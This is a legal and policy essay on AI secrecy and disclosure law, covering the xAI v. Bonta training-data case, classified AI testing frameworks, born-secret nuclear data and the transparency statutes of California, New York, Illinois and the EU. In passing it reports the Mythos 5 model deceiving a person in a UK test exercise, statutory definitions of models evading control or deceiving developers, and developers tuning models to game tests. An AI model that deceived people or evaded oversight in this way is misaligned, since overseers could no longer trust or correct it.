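Companies have the weakest case for treating safety incidents as trade secrets, at least in the United States. Keeping an incident quiet protects a company's reputation and sales rather than an advantage over competitors. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticides. It reasoned that if sales fall because published data reveal a product's harmful side effects, the product has become less valuable to consumers, but nobody has taken a trade secret. The European directive favors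 companies more, since its preamble treats likely harm to "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value. But it also protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to serve the general public interest. Technical details in an incident report, such as unreleased code, can still qualify as trade secrets under either law.

### Facts that the company does not know

A company cannot hold a fact it does not know as a trade secret, because the legal test requires information that the owner has and takes measures to guard. The developer of a frontier model therefore owns the weights but not the undiscovered reason the model gave a certain answer, even though someone might one day learn that reason from the weights.

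A company can stop outsiders from searching its model's weights for the mechanism behind its behavior by refusing to hand them over. But a researcher who works out the mechanism by querying the public chatbot, or by studying a similar open model, has not taken a trade secret. The company's terms of service may forbid such queries, but they bind only the people who accepted them.

A regulator can test a claim of secrecy by asking the company to identify the information and show it in confidence. If the company can show only the model's weights, then the weights are its secret, and it should not call an explanation of the model's behavior proprietary when it has no such explanation.

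### How far a state can compel disclosure

The European directive leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about automated credit decisions, the EU's Court of Justice left it to an authority or court to weigh secrecy against a person's right to information. In the United States, the main limit on mandatory disclosure is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

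*Monsanto* is the leading case. Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit data about it. Monsanto, a chemicals company, objected to a 1978 law that let the agency publish health and safety data and use one company's data when it considered a rival's application. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken it depended largely on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data:

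- Before October 1972, no statute promised confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it and had no claim.
- From then until the end of September 1978, the statute expressly promised to protect data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After that, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data in return for the right to sell its products, so it again had no claim.

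Even for the years of the promise, the Court would not block the law, because Monsanto could sue the government for compensation.

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request federal records, including information that a company has given to the government. The law exempts trade secrets, as well as other commercial or financial information that is "confidential". Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm before treating information as confidential. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case in which a South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop received in food-stamp payments every year. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government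 has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

A developer's embarrassing test results could therefore stay hidden in an agency's files even if they don't qualify as trade secrets. But the exemption covers only information "obtained from a person", which makes it harder to apply to results that government testers produce themselves. A 2016 amendment, which came too late for the newspaper's request, also requires an agency to foresee some harm before it withholds a record.

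### xAI v. Bonta

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. Developers do not have to submit the summary to an agency first. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no minimum company size and covers free systems. The law also applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

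The summary must address twelve topics. The developer must state who supplied or owns the datasets, whether it bought or licensed them, when it collected them and when it first used them. It must describe the types of data points and give their number, which can be a range for datasets that keep changing. It must also state whether the data include personal information, aggregate consumer information or material under copyright, trademark or patent. Finally, it must explain how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned or processed them, and whether it used synthetic (machine-generated) data.

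AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or military systems available only to federal bodies. As Hattingh points out, it has no exemption for trade secrets, but California's and New York's laws on frontier developers have one. xAI therefore had to rely on the Constitution when it sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It published a limited summary the next day and in January asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

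xAI argued on two grounds that the law was a taking. It called the law a "per se" taking, like a seizure of land, because a trade secret consists of the right to exclude others from the information, and publication destroys that right. Alternatively, it claimed a regulatory taking, which courts assess by weighing the economic loss, the character of the government's action and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. It added that California offers no way to claim compensation, which would distinguish its case from Monsanto's.

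Hattingh knows of no successful per se claim over trade secrets, and considers the regulatory claim more orthodox. xAI does have a helpful precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients. xAI's argument about expectations is weaker. It began developing models in the spring of 2023, and a legislator proposed AB 2013 in January 2024, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. For the months in between, xAI can point to the general tradition of protecting trade secrets, but not to an express promise of confidentiality like the one Monsanto had. But California cannot easily describe disclosure as a condition of entering its market, because the systems in question entered it years ago.

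Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. xAI had not shown that it had any trade secrets that the law would reach, so he did not have to decide whether the law took them. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but courts in his circuit require a plaintiff to identify its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap and had argued that the differences matter competitively, but it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry".

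xAI's motion contains a good example of the problem. It explains that many developers might take legal texts from court websites while some might use less obvious sources, such as the legal website Justia, and gain an advantage. Nowhere in the example does xAI claim to have done this. A company might reply that it cannot describe a secret in public without losing it, but courts can accept such details under seal.

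xAI also argued that the California law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. The outcome depends heavily on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Under the intermediate test for commercial speech, the state would need a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. A more lenient test, from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies to factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service.

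Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so he applied the intermediate test. PPC Land reports that he found it "strained credulity" to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. He was less sure that California had asked for no more than it needed, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

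xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point", or explain how detailed a high-level summary must be. Bernal observed that xAI had used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He considered other uncertainties, such as whether the law covers systems licensed from third parties, too abstract to decide because xAI had not alleged that it operated any such systems.

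xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its opening brief. xAI argued that California had relied only on "consumer curiosity", which even Bernal had found insufficient, and that he had refused the injunction on speculation that the state might produce something better. Several groups filed briefs on California's side. They include the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, which argues in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a relaxed standard of review.

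The appeal judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings, but the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups supporting California, thinks xAI's chances are probably low, but warns that a broad free-speech ruling could endanger almost any disclosure law. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws.

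### What the summaries reveal

The first summaries contain little that competitors or anyone else could use. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without detailing particular datasets.

OpenAI's document is short and touches on the statutory topics. Popular AI reports that the document groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A reader cannot tell from that date how recent a particular model's information is. xAI's document also uses broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a certain drawing might get a type of source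 and a period to investigate, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* ran Anthropic's summary through a commercial detector, which indicated that AI had written all of it. The article also noted that the PDF's title still included the word "DRAFT". Neither finding makes the contents false, though the title suggests that Anthropic was not very careful in preparing the document.

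The law firm Goodwin expects many developers to base their own summaries on these documents (*California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, 2026). No court has decided whether this level of detail is enough. If it is, the law poses little threat to xAI, which says its limited summary revealed no trade secrets. But the state has declined to rule out action against xAI, which is why Bernal let the company bring the case.

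A court can order a company to disclose more detail than these summaries give, but the company's answer may still be incomplete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta may have withheld titles, or it may not have searched its data thoroughly enough to find them, in which case the court would have to order a search.

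### How much secrecy developers need

The argument for protection is that developers invest heavily in their models and that disclosure would help competitors copy their work. xAI describes training runs that occupy thousands of processors for weeks and cost millions of dollars, and it credits its datasets for the success of its models against those of older rivals. It argues that if it revealed its data sources, competitors would immediately acquire whatever they lacked. It also argues that consumers care how well a model performs and could do little with technical details about datasets.

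Suing after a secret gets out is a poor substitute for keeping it. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its confidential information through former employees, but a judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026 because, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A company that did lose secrets this way might struggle to prove it. A rival that reads a secret in a summary required by law has done nothing wrong, so the company would have nobody to sue except perhaps the state.

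These are good reasons to protect a detailed list or an original technique, but they don't justify secrecy about everything to do with training data. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new rule of thumb for filtering data. The developer could disclose that it filters its data and keep the rule secret. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), from a nonprofit supporting California, compares the summary to an ingredient label, since developers do not have to hand over datasets, source code or algorithms. The comparison works for broad categories but would work less well if California required developers to name every source, as the cigarette case shows.

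Users and researchers can also use the information in ways that xAI's argument about performance doesn't address. Hattingh mentions spotting likely biases, judging the risk that someone has planted harmful data, and checking whether a model's training data included the test questions behind its advertised scores. In a brief summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers add that undisclosed data can contain personal information and illegal material. Some developers manage with less secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that open-source developers lead in transparency under a separate disclosure mandate.

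California answers the takings claim by stressing how little the summaries reveal, and the free-speech claim by stressing how useful they are. Both can be true of some facts. For example, users care whether a developer trained on their conversations, and disclosing this would hardly help a rival. But the two arguments conflict when the useful facts are detailed ones. Checking whether test questions leaked into the training data requires the kind of detailed records that a company has the strongest case for keeping secret.

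Showing those records to a limited audience would ease the conflict, and Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest. Courts already allow similar limited disclosure. xAI cites protective orders in copyright cases as evidence that training data are trade secrets, but under such an order a developer may still have to show the data to its opponents, who must keep them confidential. A regulator with the same access could check for test questions or illegal images without giving rivals a list of sources, but the illustrator would still have to sue to find out about the drawing.

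## Which facts about AI are kept secret for security, and who decides?

A court can order a developer to show its training data to an opponent in a lawsuit under seal, but information withheld for security is usually harder to obtain. The way to challenge the secrecy depends on who imposed it. A government may have classified the information, a statute may exempt it from publication, or a company may have judged it too dangerous to release.

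| Ground for secrecy | Who decides | Who can review the decision | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (US) | An official with authority to classify | Other officials, an appeals panel and, in a public-records case, a judge | After 10 years by default and 25 at most, with exceptions |
| A statutory exemption from publication | The agency that holds the record | Usually the agency on appeal, then a court | Usually no fixed date, though anyone can ask again |
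| A company's judgement of danger | The company | Nobody, unless a law or contract gives someone the right | When the company chooses |

Companies have the most freedom to decide what to keep secret. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public, asserting that it was too great a threat to cybersecurity (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 and released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. No outside body had the power to overrule either company. Some private secrecy has a deadline, however. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

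### What the US government can classify

A presidential order, not a statute, governs most classification in the United States. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official can classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify, which comes from the president or by written delegation.
- The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
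- The information belongs to one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence methods, or the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that bear on national security.
- Unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

If a developer finds out on its own that its chatbot can break into a power station's network, the condition about government control prevents officials from classifying the finding merely because it is alarming. They could classify it if an agency had run or commissioned the test.

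The classification level depends on the harm expected from disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must also set an end date, by default ten years away and usually no more than 25. Agencies can keep some material classified for longer, such as information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Frontier models go out of date within months, so even after the default ten years, a test result will usually be too old to be useful to the public.

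Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and they must leave it unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. But the rule on doubt doesn't give anyone a right to go to court. People with authorised access to the information can challenge its classification internally. Outsiders can ask the agency to review the classification, except while the information is the subject of a lawsuit.

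Outsiders mostly test classification through the Freedom of Information Act. Its first exemption covers records that officials have properly classified under the executive order, so the order's conditions become part of the legal test, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* explains. If a requester sues, the agency usually has to describe each record it withholds in a list called a Vaughn index. A judge can read the records in private, but courts give substantial weight to an agency's account of the danger of releasing them and seldom overrule it.

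### A secret framework for testing AI

A lawsuit over a seven-page document is now testing these rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", who get it early. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

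The order classifies the measuring process but not the voluntary framework, which sets out how developers take part. In early August, an unnamed White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration then went through the framework at a meeting with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026).

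Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found revealed it only "very partly". On 30 October, it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index:

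- The government withheld the framework itself as classified, as protected by a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and under the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- It withheld 28 messages to AI laboratories about trusted partners as classified, under the same 2015 law, and as confidential commercial information, because the names came from the companies' customer lists.
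- It withheld a draft executive order that discusses the programme's legal authority, under the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice alone.

Some of these grounds look weak. If the framework was unclassified in early August, as the official's remark implied, someone must have classified it later, though the official may have been speaking loosely. Officials may classify a document after a public-records request arrives, but only one document at a time and only if the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official is involved. A court could ask who classified the framework and when. In its letter, the government predicts "grave damage", a phrase that matches none of the three classification levels. The exemption for deliberations fits poorly too. It protects communications within and between agencies, but the framework was finished and officials had presented its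 contents to outside companies. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these points by early November.

Some details have leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Under Executive Order 13526, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so the government can keep withholding details that the news has already reported.

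### Nuclear secrets that a private party can create

Nuclear weapons information can be secret without any official deciding to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act protects a category called Restricted Data. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the definition applies as soon as the information exists, whoever produced it.

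Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to review the data continuously and declassify whatever they can publish "without undue risk". The Energy Department now does this job.

In 1979, the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had assembled from unclassified sources. A judge temporarily banned publication, but similar material then appeared elsewhere and, as *Born secret* notes, the case ended as moot. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech. The government has also used the rule against private technology. Energy Department officials recalled two such cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. One involved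 a laser method of separating isotopes, and the other a company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s. The House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined the rule alongside secrecy orders on patent applications and restrictions on cryptography research.

Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that under the Atomic Energy Act, a language model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. It also argues that officials could subpoena the developer to examine the model's outputs. Courts have not yet settled the question.

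The rule makes it hard for a developer to test its own model, which requires someone to ask the chatbot about weapon design and grade the answers. A grader without a security clearance may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake, and one who has a clearance may not be allowed to tell the company which answers were correct. The government can therefore know how accurate a commercial model is on weapon design when its developer does not. A correct answer might also be Restricted Data itself, which would then be stored in the company's logs.

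Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) test its models, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, but it did not disclose the findings. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs, written at a classification level its staff could see, so Anthropic could build a safeguard without learning everything the testers knew. Anthropic turned the list into its nuclear classifier, generated test prompts from the agency's examples, and sent the results back for the agency to check.

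Outsiders can check a little of this from the published figures. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms, and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. Its only errors were therefore the 5.2 per cent of weapons prompts it missed. These made up 3.8 per cent of all the test prompts, so about 73 per cent of the test prompts concerned weapons. Almost all real conversations are harmless, and a test with so few harmless prompts gives little evidence of how often the classifier would raise false alarms in ordinary use. It later flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second step cleared by reviewing flagged conversations together. Anthropic reports that the classifier works well on real traffic but gives no error rate for it.

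Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has no secrets to protect. But the *Progressive* article was written without access to classified documents, and the government still thought it dangerous. The NNSA's testers could investigate whether a model can combine public facts in the same way, but the findings are secret, so neither Khlaaf nor Anthropic can settle the argument in public.

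### Exclusions for defence and intelligence

A classified record still exists, and someone may release it one day. But when a transparency law excludes defence and intelligence altogether, an agency may never have to create the record, so facts it could easily have measured may go unmeasured.

Under Article 2(3), the European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. According to the Act's preamble, a military system must comply if police start using it for law enforcement, and a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply from the start. But the Act does not require anyone to register an excluded system, so outsiders have no easy way to check that it is used only for the excluded purposes.

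US federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and do not cover AI that is part of a national security system. A reader can therefore look up a hospital scheduling tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs but not a targeting tool in the Air Force. People who want information about the excluded uses have to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense* (2026) announces a suit on behalf of The War Horse, a news organisation, over the Defense Department's refusal to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI.

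Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government bodies to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with people directly. The exemptions largely follow Britain's Freedom of Information Act and include national security. The body that uses the tool decides whether to withhold all or part of a record, and the standard provides no appeal. Someone who suspects that a record is missing can file a freedom of information request and take a refusal to the Information Commissioner. Such requests seldom succeed when they concern the intelligence services, because the Act gives an absolute exemption to information that comes from or relates to them.

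### What government testers publish

In late 2024, the British and American AI institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The two institutes' practices have since diverged.

The American body later published evaluations of Chinese models, including a critical one of DeepSeek in September 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it has stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has no permanent leader and that officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. Without a stated reason,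 outsiders cannot tell whether the missing reports contain anything dangerous.

The UK AI Security Institute's stated policy is to keep details of its methods confidential, because developers could otherwise tune their models to its tests, and to release some results without proprietary or security-sensitive information. In 2026, it published the number of harmful runs in its Mythos 5 exercise and a description of the worst one, although the exercise embarrassed both the developer and the institute. It discloses less about chemical and biological weapons, where a good test question can help an attacker. Its December 2025 trends report gave results in these fields for many models but omitted the dangerous questions and answers behind them.

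The British example suggests that a testing body can publish a good deal without revealing dangerous details. The British institute also has more staff time to write public reports. ABC News reports that the American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's.

### Hazardous details and unchecked claims

Some details are dangerous to publish even when people have good reasons to ask for them. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to culture a pathogen, or a flaw that a model has found in banking software, can help an attacker as soon as it is published, and publication can't be undone. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. A developer who knew the NSA's exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it.

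These arguments justify keeping the content of tests secret and, for a while, the thresholds. They give much less reason to hide how often a model failed, which companies take part in a programme or what law authorises it. How long secrecy is justified also varies, because a software flaw becomes nearly harmless once users have installed the fix, while a bomb design stays dangerous.

The main argument against security secrecy is that the people who impose it also supply the evidence for it. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report from three women whose husbands had died in a bomber crash, without any judge reading it. The report, which became public decades later, described serious maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment that the Air Force had claimed to be protecting.

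The AI framework carries a similar risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It adds that there are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital or bank that fails to get early access cannot tell whether officials judged it fairly. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) goes further and argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That is not formally true, because participation is voluntary, but a company that depends on government contracts may not feel free to refuse, and outsiders cannot judge how much pressure it faces without seeing the terms.

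### Who checks the people who classify

Courts are slow, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the backlog of public-records requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the framework records would be useful for only weeks because new models were already going through the review.

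Several bodies can see classified material without waiting for a court to release it. Congress's intelligence committees can demand secret briefings, but their members usually cannot tell voters what they learn. Inspectors general investigate agencies from within, though President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, can require an agency to declassify material the agency classified in breach of the executive order, though the agency can appeal to the president. In Britain, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies, but the prime minister can make it cut passages from its reports.

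Few of these overseers can judge whether a cyber benchmark measures what the NSA thinks it measures. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the testing standards. Their staff have experience in AI and cybersecurity and can work in secure facilities, and the centres do not depend on AI developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the companies.

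## What must frontier AI developers disclose by law, and what may they leave out?

California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later. The European Union requires developers to publish less but gives its regulator much more access. All four laws let a developer keep some facts from the public, but they differ in whether anyone else can check its reasons for withholding them.

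### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

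The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law therefore does not cover a chatbot's error rate for speakers of a particular dialect, or a list of its training data, which California covers separately in AB 2013.

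Developers have to produce four kinds of document:

- Large developers publish a framework on ten topics, including how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.
- Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all this in a system card.
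- Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
- Every frontier developer reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

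A developer must publish the transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party for use. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own staff, the public gets no report on it, and the state gets only the summary.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require a report. It probably wouldn't require one for Mythos 5's conduct in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise either, since the model deceived a stranger rather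 than Anthropic and no real-world harm resulted.

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, as are the summaries on internal use and employees' whistleblower reports. The legislature explained that releasing them might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to hide a working attack, but the exemption covers the whole report, including the date and the plain description of what happened. From 2027, the emergency office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may be unable to tell which company had an incident.

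### What a developer must say about a redaction

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, public safety, US national security or its own cybersecurity, or to comply with another law. The developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A developer must describe what it redacts, but only as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, because a full description could reveal the secret. If it redacts a prompt that defeats its safety filter, for example, it could write that it removed one working attack for reasons of public safety. Readers would then know what kind of information was missing and why. Writing only "confidential information removed" would leave out both, and would seem to fall short of what the law requires.

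These descriptions resemble the Vaughn index in a federal public-records case, but in such a case a judge can also read the records. SB 53 gives no state body a right to receive the unredacted text, and only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The attorney general would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary. An employee could provide that reason, since the law protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation.

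Developers can also leave information out without redacting it, because the law requires only summaries of assessments and results from large developers. If a developer runs forty tests and describes thirty, the redaction rule doesn't require it to mention the other ten, because it has removed nothing from the document. The main safeguard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that described only the successful tests might violate it, but the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

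Security secrecy also limits the act, which does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. For example, if a federal agency tested a model under a contract that forbade the company to reveal the results, California could not make the company publish them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and negotiated a rewrite with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's thresholds and definitions, and its redaction rule differs from California's by only a few words. As in California, incident reports are exempt from public records law.

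The two states' incident rules differ mainly in the reporting deadline. New York gives a developer 72 hours from deciding that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states can let a developer meet their incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, but only New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report. In California, a federal agency could therefore receive an incident report that the state does not.

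New York may also learn more over time. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and it can consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a duty to send it the frameworks. The statute does not specify whether the office could demand unredacted frameworks. A developer would probably resist, but the office could argue that a copy with the same redactions as the public one would add nothing.

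Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out that it goes significantly further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must publish a framework and be audited starting in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

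The auditor is the only outsider in the three states with a legal right to see the unredacted documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises, take no copies and keep them confidential. Because the act's rule on redactions is in the same section as the duties the auditor checks, the auditor can report a breach if it finds that a developer used a weak trade secrecy claim to redact an embarrassing result.

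However, the developer may redact the auditor's report before publishing it, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general get the redacted version too. The act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, but no provision requires the developer to hand it over. The audit also measures compliance rather than safety, so an auditor can confirm that a developer ran every test it promised in its framework without deciding whether those were the right tests.

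### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act covers many more models. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American states' threshold. Above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although the Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ figure. Article 2(3) excludes systems used only for defence or national security.

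Margoni and King (2026) describe the disclosure rules in Article 53 as a tiered architecture. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what each audience gets:

- The public gets a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model.
- Downstream firms, which build the model into their own products, get enough documentation to understand its abilities and limits. The minimum contents, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, include the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data.
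- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets a technical file if it asks. National authorities can ask for it too.

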